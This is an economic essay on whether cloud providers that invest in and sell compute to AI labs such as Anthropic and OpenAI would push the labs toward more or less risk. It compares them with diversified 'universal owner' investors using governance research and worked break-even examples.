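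The effect also depends on which company owns the shares. Hunold and Schluetter note that final prices tend to fall when a supplier owns a non-controlling stake in its customer. A customer's stake in its supplier, the case Greenlee and Raskovich examined, does not have this effect. If Amazon takes a dollar off Anthropic's bill, Anthropic's profit rises by a dollar, and about 15 cents of that belongs to Amazon. A discount therefore costs Amazon slightly less than it would cost a supplier with no shares. Discounts also reduce *m*. This research supports the prediction that such labs will buy more compute, but it suggests that they will pay less for it.

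A less flattering comparison is with tunnelling, which Johnson, La Porta and colleagues define in *Tunnelling* (2000) as the transfer of assets and profits out of a company to its controlling shareholder. One of their cases looks a little like a compute contract. The Peronnet family, which controlled a French company, set up a second company, owned only by family members, to build a warehouse and lease it to the first. A minority shareholder sued, arguing that the family had taken an opportunity that belonged to the first company. The court ruled for the family because the first company's sales had grown and the warehouse had a legitimate business purpose, but it never asked whether the rent was fair. Johnson and colleagues write that American and British courts would have been much more suspicious, and would have looked for an independent valuation or the approval of independent directors.

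Anthropic's purchases from Amazon and Google do not meet this definition of tunnelling, because neither investor controls Anthropic and Johnson and colleagues explicitly exclude excessive investment. Overpriced compute could count as tunnelling if the seller controlled the lab, but too much compute at a fair price could not. The supplier-investor in the example gains from the quantity sold, so a court or an independent director who checked only the price would miss the problem.

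A rule could also protect the other shareholders' profits directly. *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership* (Hunold and Petrishcheva, 2022) compares two such protections for a company whose controlling owner is entitled to half its profits. In the paper's example, the owner makes the company turn away business, which cuts the company's profit from 100 to 70. If the owner may take out at most 40 before sharing the rest, the owner's income falls from 70 to 55, so it bears only half the loss. If the owner must instead leave at least 60 to be shared, its income falls from 70 to 40, and it bears the whole loss.

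The same reasoning applies to the $10 billion purchase. If Amazon had to bear Anthropic's whole $2 billion loss, its gain would fall from $3.6 billion to $1.9 billion. More importantly, it would lose money on any compute that was worth less to Anthropic than it cost Amazon to provide. FTC staff suggested that the actual arrangements might do the opposite, with hyperscalers using cloud commitments to limit what they could lose on their investments and on the infrastructure they build for the labs.

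### The strategy of making models cheap

Compute and AI models are complementary goods, so a hyperscaler also gains when models become cheaper. The programmer Joel Spolsky explained the resulting strategy in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002): "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". Commoditising a product means making it so interchangeable that competition drives its price close to its cost.

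Spolsky's best example is Microsoft, which licensed its operating system to IBM without giving IBM exclusive rights, then sold it to hundreds of makers of compatible computers. Competition among those makers pushed down the price of computers, so more people bought them, and each buyer needed an operating system. Netscape similarly gave away its web browser because it hoped to make money from servers.

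By this logic, a company that sells compute should want many labs to offer powerful models at low prices. Amazon's behaviour is consistent with this: its Bedrock service, through which AWS customers run AI models, offers Anthropic's Claude alongside models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Amazon earns something whichever model a customer picks, and it reported that the amount of text passing through Bedrock had grown nearly 17-fold in a year.

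The strategy gives a supplier-investor different interests from those the payoff formula implies. Amazon sells compute, so it gains from a price war between labs if cheaper models lead people to use them much more. But it also loses as a shareholder in Anthropic, because a price war would reduce Anthropic's profits. Anthropic's prospectus lists lower prices as a risk. Both interests still favour faster progress, but a seller of compute benefits from progress across the whole industry and has no special reason to want one lab to lead.

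Spolsky doubted that hardware companies could carry out this strategy. He argued that software makers can easily make hardware interchangeable, but that hardware makers would find it "incredibly hard" to do the same to software, because people get used to a program and dislike even small changes. AI models are probably easier to swap than the office software he had in mind, particularly when a service such as Bedrock offers them side by side. If customers switch freely, labs have to compete harder on price and on how quickly they release better models.

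### Market share in the cloud

A leading model can also bring customers to a particular cloud. A company that wants to use Claude with its own records often finds it easier to keep those records with a cloud provider that offers Claude, and then pays that provider for storage and databases as well. The formula leaves out this profit because it comes from the lab's customers.

The cloud providers' marketplaces have become one of Anthropic's main sales channels. They accounted for 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The figure for the first nine months suggests that the share fell to roughly 40 percent in the third quarter. Even so, marketplace sales came to about $6.8 billion that quarter.

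*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) reports Reuters calculations of the fees on these sales, based on a confidential version of the prospectus. Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon's and Google's clouds in 2025 and paid the two companies about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of sales. If the same rate applied to all marketplace sales in the first half of 2026, the three hyperscalers collected about $1.25 billion.

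These marketplace fees give the hyperscalers a reason to want Anthropic's sales to grow, and they collect the fees even when Anthropic rents its compute from someone else. But they earn no fees from compute that brings Anthropic no customers, so this income is more like an ordinary shareholder's than their profit on compute is.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models were less useful in practice than those of rivals. A cloud provider that depended on Claude to attract customers would have wanted a better model quickly. Amazon was less exposed because it could sell those customers OpenAI's models on the same service. While OpenAI's API was exclusive to Azure, Microsoft had a stronger interest in a single lab's lead.

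### The hyperscalers' own models

All three hyperscalers also develop their own AI models. When a company chooses Claude over Google's Gemini, Google may earn money on Anthropic's compute and shares, but it loses a Gemini customer. If that customer would have brought Google $100 million in profit, and its use of Claude brings Google only $40 million in total, Google is $60 million worse off.

This gives a hyperscaler a reason to hold its partner back, or at least to put its own teams first when chips are short. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its dependence on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to compute, as 龙 reported. The cloud providers can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how much capacity they give it and how hard they promote its models. FTC staff were also concerned that a hyperscaler could use its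 partner's technical information to improve competing products.

Having its own models therefore gives a hyperscaler less reason to want its partner lab to move faster, but no reason to want slower AI. Google might prefer that Gemini overtake Claude, and it would train Gemini on the same kinds of chips. Competition between a lab and its investor can even make both move faster.

### When other customers want the same chips

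The worked example assumes that Amazon's $3.9 billion profit depends on Anthropic, but when capacity is scarce, Amazon could earn it from another customer. The relevant margin is the extra profit per dollar over what the next-best customer would bring in, which is close to zero in a severe shortage. Amazon would then lose about $0.3 billion on the purchase in the example, just like a shareholder with no cloud business.

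Compute shortages have been common. FTC staff cited reports that some AI developers waited months for servers in 2023. Amazon's latest results suggest that it has plenty of customers. AWS sales grew 39 percent in a year, the fastest rate in nearly five years, and Amazon expects growth of more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. It has recently signed agreements with Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others. With this much demand, the full 39 percent margin overstates what Amazon gains from a sale to Anthropic today, although the growth does not prove that every chip has a second buyer at the same price.

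Over several years, however, cloud providers can add capacity. Amazon's annual spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, enough to turn its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, into an outflow of $42.4 billion. If Amazon builds a data centre only because a lab signed a long contract, the profit from that data centre depends on the lab. Some of the hardware also suits one lab better than others. The FTC staff found that the partnerships included plans to design chips around the labs' models, and another customer might pay less for such chips.

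Scarcity also weakens the argument more for compute that is worth less to the lab. For Amazon to gain from compute that is useless to Anthropic, it must earn at least 14.7 cents more per dollar from Anthropic than from the next customer. If the compute returns 80 cents on the dollar, Amazon needs to earn only 2.9 cents more. In a tight market, then, a supplier-investor may still want the lab to buy somewhat more compute than the other owners want, but it probably won't want the lab to waste money.

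Until Anthropic's spending reaches its minimum commitment, extra use brings Amazon no more revenue, and Amazon has to pay for the electricity. Amazon might even prefer that Anthropic leave the chips idle if Amazon could rent them to someone else in the meantime. Amazon's interest in larger purchases is therefore strongest when the two companies negotiate a contract and when Anthropic needs more than the minimum.

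A slump in demand would reverse the effect of scarcity. A supplier would depend heavily on its lab's spending, and almost the whole margin on that spending would be a gain, because few other customers would buy the capacity. But the lab would also be most likely to have trouble paying then, and a supplier cannot recover what it has already spent on capacity by selling more compute to a customer that is running out of cash.

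### Safety research also uses compute

A lab can spend more on compute without taking more risk. It can use the same chips to test a model for dangerous abilities, monitor what the model does for customers, or study why it behaves as it does. Amazon earns the same margin on all of these uses.

Safety research can suit a supplier-investor better than an ordinary shareholder. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on compute for research that makes its models safer but brings in no revenue. A shareholder with a 14.7 percent stake loses $147 million and may well object. A supplier-investor with the same stake and a 39 percent margin on the compute gains $243 million. It gains because its margin is larger than its share of the lab's loss, which is also why it can tolerate wasteful spending.

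A cloud investor's interests conflict with safety when caution means using less compute. This can happen when a lab delays a release, trains a smaller model, pauses training or refuses to serve some customers. Of these, a short delay filled with extra testing would hurt the investor least, because the testing would use compute and so replace some of the lost sales.

Risk matters to the supplier too, because it can lose a customer after an accident. In the earlier example, releasing a model three months early increased the lab's profit by $600 million and gained the supplier-investor $244 million in total. Suppose the early release also carries some risk of an accident. An ordinary shareholder would accept that risk if the expected cost to the lab (the cost of an accident multiplied by its probability) was below $600 million. If an accident would reduce the lab's profits but not its compute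 purchases, the supplier-investor would accept an expected cost to the lab of up to about $1.66 billion.

That gap closes if an accident also drives away users and the lab buys less compute. If purchases fell by $400 million for every $600 million of lost profit, the same ratio in which the early release raised them, the supplier-investor's limit would also be $600 million. A minimum spending commitment protects the supplier against part of this loss, but only while the lab can still pay. The supplier should therefore be most willing to risk accidents that hurt the lab's profits without threatening its survival.

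## The view that owners of the whole market would accept less risk

An accident at an AI lab could do damage far beyond the lab and its suppliers. The investors in the early-release example counted only the losses to the lab and its supplier. A universal owner also holds shares in the banks, airlines and retailers that the accident might hit, so it would count those losses too. On this view, it would want labs to take less risk than a hyperscaler would accept.

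### Universal-owner theory

The theory began with a change in who owned American companies. *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (Hawley and Williams, 1997) observed that by the 1990s pension funds, mutual funds and similar institutions held more than half the shares of the 1,000 largest US companies. These institutions are fiduciaries, legally required to manage money in the interests of the people it belongs to. In *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), Hawley and Williams argued that these institutions had become "universal owners", because their holdings cover a broad cross section of the economy.

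Such an owner can value things that look like pure cost to a single company. Robert Monks and Nell Minow gave vocational education, pollution and retraining as examples in a 1996 book quoted in *Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022). Hawley wrote in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics* (2011) that universal owners' long-term interests largely coincide with those of the economy as a whole.

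Pension funds often hire asset managers such as BlackRock to invest for them, and the manager usually votes the shares. *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* proposes calling these firms "universal managers". The distinction between owner and manager matters because the theory describes what the owner wants, while the manager has its own business to run.

Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, based his version on portfolio theory. An index fund that owns both Burger King and McDonald's gains little or nothing when Burger King wins business from McDonald's, but owning many companies doesn't protect the fund from systemic risk. Gordon concluded that index funds should spend less effort on improving individual companies' performance and more on reducing dangers to the whole economy. For example, a fund should consider siding with a large bank's management when activist investors want the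 bank to take bigger risks.

Gordon named climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability as suitable targets. He did not list AI, but an AI catastrophe would meet his main criterion, that the harm lowers share prices throughout the market by damaging the economy.

The legal scholar Madison Condon had already applied similar reasoning to ExxonMobil. In the example, as Gordon describes it, shareholders force the company, which accounts for about 1 percent of global carbon emissions, to cut production drastically. Using William Nordhaus's model of how emissions affect economic output, Condon calculated that a diversified investor would gain overall even if ExxonMobil's shares fell sharply.

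### A break-even probability

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a hyperscaler worth $2.5 trillion is considering an AI project that would raise its value by $50 billion. The project also adds a probability *p* of a catastrophe that destroys $100 trillion of market value, including the hyperscaler's own. An investor should accept the project only if the gain is larger than *p* times the loss, so the highest acceptable probability is

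*p* = gain to the investor ÷ loss to the investor.

For someone who owns only the hyperscaler, this is $50 billion divided by $2.5 trillion, or 2 percent. For a universal owner, it is $50 billion divided by $100 trillion, or 0.05 percent. (An owner with 1 percent of every company gets the same 0.05 percent, because its gain and its loss both shrink by a factor of 100.) If the true probability is 1 percent, the hyperscaler's expected loss is $25 billion, half the gain, and the whole market's is $1 trillion, 20 times the gain.

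Both investors lose everything in the catastrophe, but the project adds 2 percent to the value of the hyperscaler and only 0.05 percent to the value of the whole market. Someone with half their money in the hyperscaler and half in an index fund would gain about 1 percent, and so would accept a risk of about 1 percent. An executive whose wealth is mostly company shares would therefore have a limit much closer to the hyperscaler's than to the universal owner's.

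The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The hyperscaler's managers act for shareholders who own nothing else, although many of its shareholders are in fact index funds.
- The universal owner holds the same fraction of every listed company, and the catastrophe makes all of them worthless.
- Investors care only about the expected amount of money. Investors who dislike risk would accept less of it.
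- The $50 billion is certain, and investors keep it even if the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe destroyed the gain too, the hyperscaler's limit would fall slightly, to 1.96 percent.
- The gain and the possible loss come at the same time, so nobody has to discount the future.
- Everyone knows *p*. In practice the hyperscaler and a pension fund could disagree about it by a factor of 10 or more.
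- The project neither helps nor harms any other company unless the catastrophe happens.
- If the hyperscaler drops the project, the added risk disappears.

That final assumption fails if a competitor would run the same project. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock raised this objection to Condon's example, arguing that other oil producers, including state-owned ones, might pump what ExxonMobil did not. Suppose rivals would create four-fifths of the AI risk anyway. Cancelling the project would then remove only a fifth of the risk, so both owners would accept a total risk five times as high, at 0.25 percent for the universal owner and 10 percent for the hyperscaler. The universal owner would still be 40 times as cautious as the hyperscaler.

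A universal owner also holds shares in the listed rivals, so it could press all of them to hold back together. It has no such influence over a state laboratory or a privately held company.

### The gains from AI in the rest of the economy

A universal owner shares in AI's benefits as well as its dangers. If the project also makes other companies more productive, a fund that owns them gains from that, while an investor who owns only the hyperscaler does not. The table keeps the hyperscaler's gain at $50 billion and changes only the effect on other listed companies.

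| Effect on other companies' value | Gain to the whole market | Hyperscaler's limit | Universal owner's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$40 billion | $10 billion | 2% | 0.01% |
| None | $50 billion | 2% | 0.05% |
| +$950 billion | $1 trillion | 2% | 1% |
| +$1.95 trillion | $2 trillion | 2% | 2% |
| +$3.95 trillion | $4 trillion | 2% | 4% |

If the hyperscaler gets most of its $50 billion by taking customers from rivals, as in the first row, the universal owner has very little reason to accept any risk. But if other companies gain more than 39 times as much as the hyperscaler, the universal owner would accept more risk than the hyperscaler, which is a serious problem for the view that universal owners are always more cautious. A technology that raised profits in nearly every industry could plausibly produce gains that large, but one project by one company probably would not.

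Higher profits across the market can also come at workers' expense. When companies replace staff with AI, a universal owner counts the lower wage bill as a gain even if the workers lose just as much.

Labs often have to choose between releasing a model now and releasing it later with better safeguards, and a delay costs a universal owner much less than cancellation. In the case where the whole market gains $2 trillion, a one-year delay would reduce the present value of that gain by about $131 billion at a discount rate of 7 percent. If waiting removed the added risk, the universal owner would accept a risk of only 0.13 percent to avoid the delay. The hyperscaler would be exactly as cautious if its customers simply waited, because it would lose only about $3.3 billion. In a race, however, a rival with a safer product could sign up those customers during the delay. The hyperscaler could then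 lose its entire $50 billion, so it would still accept a risk of 2 percent.

### Limited liability and unrecorded deaths

Even the universal owner's limit on risk is too high from the public's standpoint, partly because of limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but people harmed by the company cannot normally claim the shareholders' other property.

Suppose an AI accident causes $10 trillion of damage to households and small businesses but leaves other listed companies unharmed. The victims sue and win everything the hyperscaler has, $2.5 trillion, and bear the remaining $7.5 trillion themselves. A universal owner loses only its hyperscaler shares, so its limit is 2 percent, the same as for someone who owns only the hyperscaler. If shareholders had to pay for all the damage, the limit would be 0.5 percent. Spreading investments across the market makes an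 owner more careful about harm to other companies in its portfolio, but not about harm to anyone else.

Deaths are the larger omission. Share prices may fall when people die, because companies lose workers and customers, but no portfolio includes the value of the lives lost. Suppose the $100 trillion catastrophe also kills 90 million people, and society values preventing each death at $10 million. The deaths add $900 trillion to the loss. The public would then accept the $50 billion project only if the risk were below 0.005 percent, a tenth of the universal owner's limit. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, the limit would fall to about 0.00006 percent, even without counting future generations.

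Gordon accepts much of this criticism. He writes that the grander claims for universal owners depend on a "four-way sleight of hand". These claims leave out four facts: the people whose money the funds invest have interests apart from their portfolios, wealthy households own most shares, much of the economy is privately held, and governments will not hand power to asset managers. By Hawley and Williams's count, about half of Americans had no stake in the stock market, even through a pension.

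*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023) found a similar gap between countries. It examined BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds, which held $1.4 trillion in assets. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 percent of the world's people and 15 percent of its output, but they supplied only 8 percent of the revenues of the companies in those funds. An AI disaster that mostly hurt people in poor countries would barely affect the portfolio of a so-called universal owner.

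### Shareholders who care about more than money

Universal-owner theory assumes that investors want only money. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) makes the separate argument that shareholders are ordinary people who also have ethical concerns, and that companies should take those concerns into account. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution damage may want a company they part-own to do the same.

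In their model, a company chooses between a "clean" action and a more profitable "dirty" one that does damage *d* to other people. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ (lambda), from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who counts it in full. The shareholder votes for the clean action if

clean profit > dirty profit − λ × *d*.

Suppose a lab can make $50 billion with a hasty release or $40 billion with a careful one, and the hasty release does $30 billion of damage to other people. Any shareholder whose λ is above one-third votes for the careful release.

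Hart and Zingales assume that the damage does not affect shareholders directly, but Condon and Gordon must assume that it does, because in their arguments a universal owner acts only to protect its own portfolio. The arguments are compatible, and ethical concern can partly account for the deaths that the portfolio does not record. A universal owner who gives those 90 million deaths a weight of one-tenth adds $90 trillion to the loss and accepts a risk of up to about 0.026 percent, roughly half the limit based on financial losses alone.

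Ethical concern may have little effect unless shareholders make the decision themselves. In the model, people who would vote against a dirty action will still pay full price for the company's shares if they had no part in the decision. Most people who invest through an index fund never vote on what its companies do. Hart and Zingales therefore want asset managers to follow their investors' preferences, and favour shareholder votes on company policy. *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) adds that shareholder welfare explains why some investors push companies to take actions that may lower the companies' market value.

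### Whether fund managers would act on it

Tallarita, then at Harvard Law School, wrote about climate change, but most of his objections concern the fund managers who would have to carry out the theory. The managers have little financial incentive to do so because they keep only a small part of what they earn for clients. Suppose a manager holds 5 percent of all shares for clients and charges 0.1 percent a year. If the hyperscaler's project carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, stopping it would be worth $47.5 billion to the clients but only $47.5 million a year in fees to the manager.

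That is still enough to pay for a sizeable team of analysts. Gordon argues that fees give managers a reason to act, because a crash would shrink the assets on which they charge. But rival managers would benefit just as much without paying for the work. Gordon also gives an example that counts against relying too heavily on fees. A manager with 5 percent of Apple could earn an extra $7.5 million a year by raising Apple's value by 5 percent, yet managers do not act as though such sums motivate them. His explanation is that most of Apple's gain would come from other companies in the same fund. That explanation does not apply to a catastrophe, because nothing else in the fund could offset the loss.

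Tallarita's point about time is much weaker for AI than for climate change. He calculates that an index fund with 1 percent of the world economy would pay more than $809 million in 2023 to prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2150, if it discounted the future at 2 percent a year, roughly the rate most experts recommend for society. At the stock market's 7 percent, it would pay only about $2 million. But if the danger is five years away, preventing a dollar of loss is worth 91 cents today at the lower rate and 71 cents at the higher one. Investors who expect dangerous AI within a few years cannot use discounting as a reason to ignore it.

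#### Conflicts between clients

Large asset managers run many funds whose clients have different interests. Tallarita simulated a cut in carbon emissions that would take $1 trillion from the value of oil companies and add $1.2 trillion to the value of all others, so the market as a whole would gain. State Street's S&P 500 fund would gain $2.6 billion, but its much smaller energy fund would lose $4.2 billion, and State Street's funds in the simulation would lose overall. When he assumed that large companies benefit proportionally less from the cut than small ones, most of the big index funds lost too.

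Technology funds create the same conflict over AI. Suppose a technology fund owns equal fractions of four hyperscalers, each worth $2.5 trillion, and nothing else. It would support the $50 billion project at any risk up to 0.5 percent, while a fund that owned the whole market would oppose it above 0.05 percent. If the risk fell between those levels, a manager of both funds should vote their shares in opposite directions, because it owes a duty to the investors in each. But Tallarita notes that one central office usually decides how all of a manager's funds vote.

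Condon sees central voting as an advantage because it lets the manager act for its clients as a group. A regulator is also unlikely to intervene. Condon counted only one SEC enforcement action over conflicted voting, in 2009. Tallarita replies that investors in the energy funds would move their money elsewhere and might sue. This seems the better argument when the sacrifice is large and obvious. It is much less convincing for a vote to ask a lab to test its models more thoroughly, since few investors in a technology fund would leave over that.

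#### The duties of company directors

A fund can vote however it likes within its duties to clients, but a company's directors must serve the company. Kahan and Rock doubt that directors may sacrifice the company's profits to help shareholders who own other companies. Gordon (2023) answers that the law already lets boards accommodate a controlling shareholder, and asks why diversified shareholders should be different. He cites *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, in which a parent company had its subsidiary pay such large dividends that the subsidiary could not afford opportunities of its own. The parent used its share of the dividends to look for oil.

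A Delaware court later ruled that directors may consider what diversified investors want when they choose a business strategy, but that the law does not compel them to, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024). The court also outlined ways for companies to require directors to do this. A hyperscaler's board could therefore turn down the $50 billion project for the sake of its diversified shareholders, but those shareholders could not force it to in court.

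This ruling answers only part of the objection, because giving directors permission does not resolve two other conflicts. In *Fiduciary Deadlock*, Tallarita argues that managing companies for the benefit of whole portfolios also puts asset managers in conflict with their clients, and controlling shareholders in conflict with minority ones.

#### Companies that index funds cannot outvote

Index funds have the least influence over companies that already have a dominant owner. Tallarita examined 253 oil, gas and coal companies and found that those with an insider holding more than 5 percent of the shares made up about two-thirds of the group's market value. Dharmapala and Khanna found in *Controlling Externalities* (2021) that index funds engage on environmental issues mostly with companies in countries where ownership is widely spread.

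Both labs also have a dominant owner: the OpenAI Foundation at OpenAI and the founders' company at Anthropic. A universal owner who wanted slower development would therefore have to persuade those owners or pressure the hyperscalers.

Supporters of the theory can point to research by José Azar and colleagues, cited by Gordon, that found evidence that engagement by the three largest index fund managers reduced companies' carbon emissions. The columnist Matt Levine, responding to a draft of Tallarita's article, wrote that if governments do not act on climate change, BlackRock probably will. Tallarita agrees that governments have acted too slowly but fears that faith in index funds could weaken support for laws that would do more. Support for AI laws could weaken in the same way if politicians came to believe that shareholders were already restraining the labs.

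### Applying the theory to AI

*Financing Our Final Hour* extends the concern about investor-owned companies to those developing artificial general intelligence. It calls the implications of global catastrophic risks for corporate governance "chronically understudied".

Investors have already started to press companies on AI. Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, praised a coalition that uses its members' capital to push for steps to reduce AI risk. The coalition focuses on "ethical AI", a much wider subject than catastrophe, so its work does not show that investors would give up large profits to avoid a disaster.

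Alex Friedman goes much further in *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda on AI*, arguing that large, diversified asset owners are the only institutions able to impose the necessary limits on AI when countries cannot agree. He proposes a "capital compact", under which a neutral non-profit would run a standard system for disclosing and comparing AI risks. He expects it to avoid the fate of failed climate coalitions, whose pledges seemed to cost investors money, because it would treat AI as a question of risk management.

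Disclosure would help a universal owner estimate *p*, which it needs before it can object to a project. But at a risk of 0.1 percent, stopping the project in the example would save the market an expected $100 billion and cost the hyperscaler $50 billion. A fund that held mostly hyperscaler shares would then have the same reason to leave the compact as an energy fund had to resist climate pledges.

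## The view that the two kinds of owner differ little

In the break-even example, an investor who owned only the hyperscaler accepted 40 times as much risk as a universal owner. But few of a real hyperscaler's large shareholders are like that investor. Several are fund managers whose clients own shares in most of the stock market, so a hyperscaler that served its shareholders well might already be fairly cautious.

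### Index funds among the hyperscalers' owners

US companies list their largest shareholders in the proxy statement that they send out before an annual meeting. Vanguard and BlackRock, the two largest managers of index funds, both appear in Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) and Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025). Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, lists BlackRock and gives an older figure for Vanguard. All these fund figures come from filings made in February 2024. The table adds newer estimates from *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)*, a page on the data site Investing.com, from Simply Wall St for Alphabet, and from the dollar values in Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?*

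| Company | Vanguard | BlackRock | State Street | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 8.95% in the proxy statement, 9.67% in the newer estimate | 7.30%, newer estimate 8.09% | 4.12% | 0.03% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 5.9%, nearly 7% in May 2026 | About 3.6% | 8.9%, almost all of it held by Jeff Bezos |
| Alphabet, share of all stock | 7.93% | 6.69% | 3.4% | About 9.2% for Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
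| Alphabet, share of votes | About 3.5% | 2.5% | Not listed | 54.3% |

These managers also run funds that hold only technology companies, so the percentages somewhat overstate what universal owners hold.

Even a little concern for the rest of the market would make a hyperscaler much more careful. Suppose its managers treat a dollar lost by another listed company as equal to *w* dollars lost by their own. With the break-even example's figures, in billions of dollars, the highest risk they would accept is

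*p* = 50 ÷ (2,500 + *w* × 97,500).

The limit is 2 percent if *w* is 0 and falls to the universal owner's 0.05 percent if *w* is 1. At a *w* of only 0.1, it is already 0.41 percent, because the other companies are together worth 39 times as much as the hyperscaler. The argument therefore doesn't depend on managers caring about the whole market as much as an index fund does.

The argument fits Microsoft best, because the three fund managers hold about 22 percent of the company and no founder or executive has a large block. It fits Alphabet worst, because the founders, Page and Brin, hold shares with ten votes each. These give them 52.7 percent of the votes, enough to defeat any proposal the funds support. All ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026 failed.

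Each Amazon share has one vote, but Bezos, the company's founder and executive chair, owns 8.8 percent of the shares. His holding was worth $255 billion in May 2026, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, and someone with that much money in one company is far from a universal owner. Bezos also helps run an AI company, Project Prometheus. A fund of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, pointed out in a shareholder proposal that Project Prometheus could become Amazon's competitor or business partner.

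### What the managers are paid for

Managers, rather than funds, decide how much a hyperscaler invests in a lab, and their pay gives them little reason to set *w* above zero. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has a salary of $365,000. At the end of 2025 he also had 1.05 million unvested Amazon shares, then worth $242 million, the last of which vest in 2031. When Amazon's share price halved in 2022, his pay was minus $148 million on an SEC measure that counts changes in the value of such shares.

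Jassy therefore has a strong reason to avoid anything that could ruin Amazon in the next few years. But his shares give him no financial reason to avoid an accident that hurts banks and airlines without affecting Amazon's share price. Amazon says its pay aligns executives with shareholders, but it aligns them only with shareholders' interests as owners of Amazon.

Microsoft's pay rules may even push *w* slightly below zero. Stock awards made up $84 million of the $96.5 million that Satya Nadella received for the year to June 2025. Microsoft lists five measures as the most important for executive pay, and one is the return on its shares compared with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. If an AI accident took 5 percent off Microsoft's shares and 10 percent off the index, Microsoft would do better on that measure. Nadella would still lose money on his shares, so the measure gives him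 little reason to welcome an accident. Another of the five measures is revenue from Azure and other cloud services, which ties executives' pay directly to selling compute.

The funds could object, but they get few chances to vote on such decisions. Amazon spoke with 66 of its 100 largest outside shareholders between the start of 2025 and its 2026 meeting. None of the four shareholder proposals in its 2026 proxy statement was about how much risk Amazon should accept through Anthropic; two concerned climate commitments, one concerned charities and one concerned the independence of the chair.

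Microsoft's shareholders voted on a more closely related matter in 2025, a proposal for a report on whether customers misuse the company's AI and cloud services to violate human rights. It won over 26 percent support, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street could have supplied most of that themselves, so either at least one of them did not support the proposal or almost every other shareholder voted against it. The proposal is on the ballot again for 8 December 2026. Because it concerns military customers and similar cases, even a majority would be weak evidence of how the funds would vote on catastrophic risk.

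### A large company has more to lose

A hyperscaler might also be careful for selfish reasons. Outside shareholders held $3.6 trillion of Microsoft's stock at the end of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), and much of that value comes from businesses that have little to do with OpenAI. Those businesses also affect the chief executive's pay. Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in the latest year because of weaker revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*.

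The legal scholar Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company unable to pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which can make small companies more dangerous. Suppose a risky release would earn $20 billion but might cause an accident that does $10 trillion of damage to other people, and a court would make the company pay as much of the damage as it could. A start-up worth $200 billion would accept up to a 10 percent chance of the accident. A company worth $3.6 trillion would accept up to about 0.56 percent, and one able to pay for all the damage would accept up to 0.2 percent.

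The big company is much closer to the right answer than the start-up is, but the labs have grown. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.10 trillion at its listing price, and a company of that value would accept at most about 1.8 percent, roughly three times Microsoft's limit. The start-up's limit is 18 times Microsoft's.

Damage to a hyperscaler's reputation could matter more than a lawsuit, because a lab's investors are not normally liable for what the lab does. In the earlier example, the supplier-investor gained $244 million from a model released three months early. If an accident drove away enough of its other customers to cut its $3.6 trillion value by 1 percent, it would lose $36 billion. On average, the early release would then lose it money if the risk of such an accident were above about 0.7 percent, even if the lab itself were unharmed. A shareholder with no other business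 would not face this $36 billion loss.

This works well for scandals, where customers know whom to blame and can switch to a competitor, but much less well for harm that spreads through the economy. Suppose an AI catastrophe costs listed companies $10 trillion of their $100 trillion total value, with each company losing in proportion to its size. Microsoft's shareholders would lose $360 billion, less than 4 cents of each dollar lost. At recent share prices, the shareholders of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet together would bear about 11 cents. They would bear an even smaller share of any harm to households, unless the victims could sue the companies successfully.

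A hyperscaler could gain from some kinds of harm. For example, after a wave of AI-assisted attacks on companies' own servers, many victims might move their data to a large cloud provider. A universal owner would count the victims' losses as well as the cloud provider's new sales.

### Suppliers with stakes in both labs

The labs' investors are also increasingly backing both companies. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic in November 2025. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion paid first and $35 billion subject to conditions, according to the two companies' announcement. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to its $38 billion contract with AWS. At the funding round's $852 billion valuation, Amazon's first payment bought about 1.8 percent of OpenAI, and the full $50 billion would buy about 5.9 percent.

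| Supplier | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic | Compute promised by OpenAI | Compute promised by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Roughly 27% in October 2025, possibly about 23% now | At least 0.09% | $250 billion | At least $47.2 billion |
| Amazon | About 1.8% from the first payment | 14.6% | $138 billion | At least $110.0 billion |
| Google | None announced | 13.4% | Not announced | At least about $121.3 billion |

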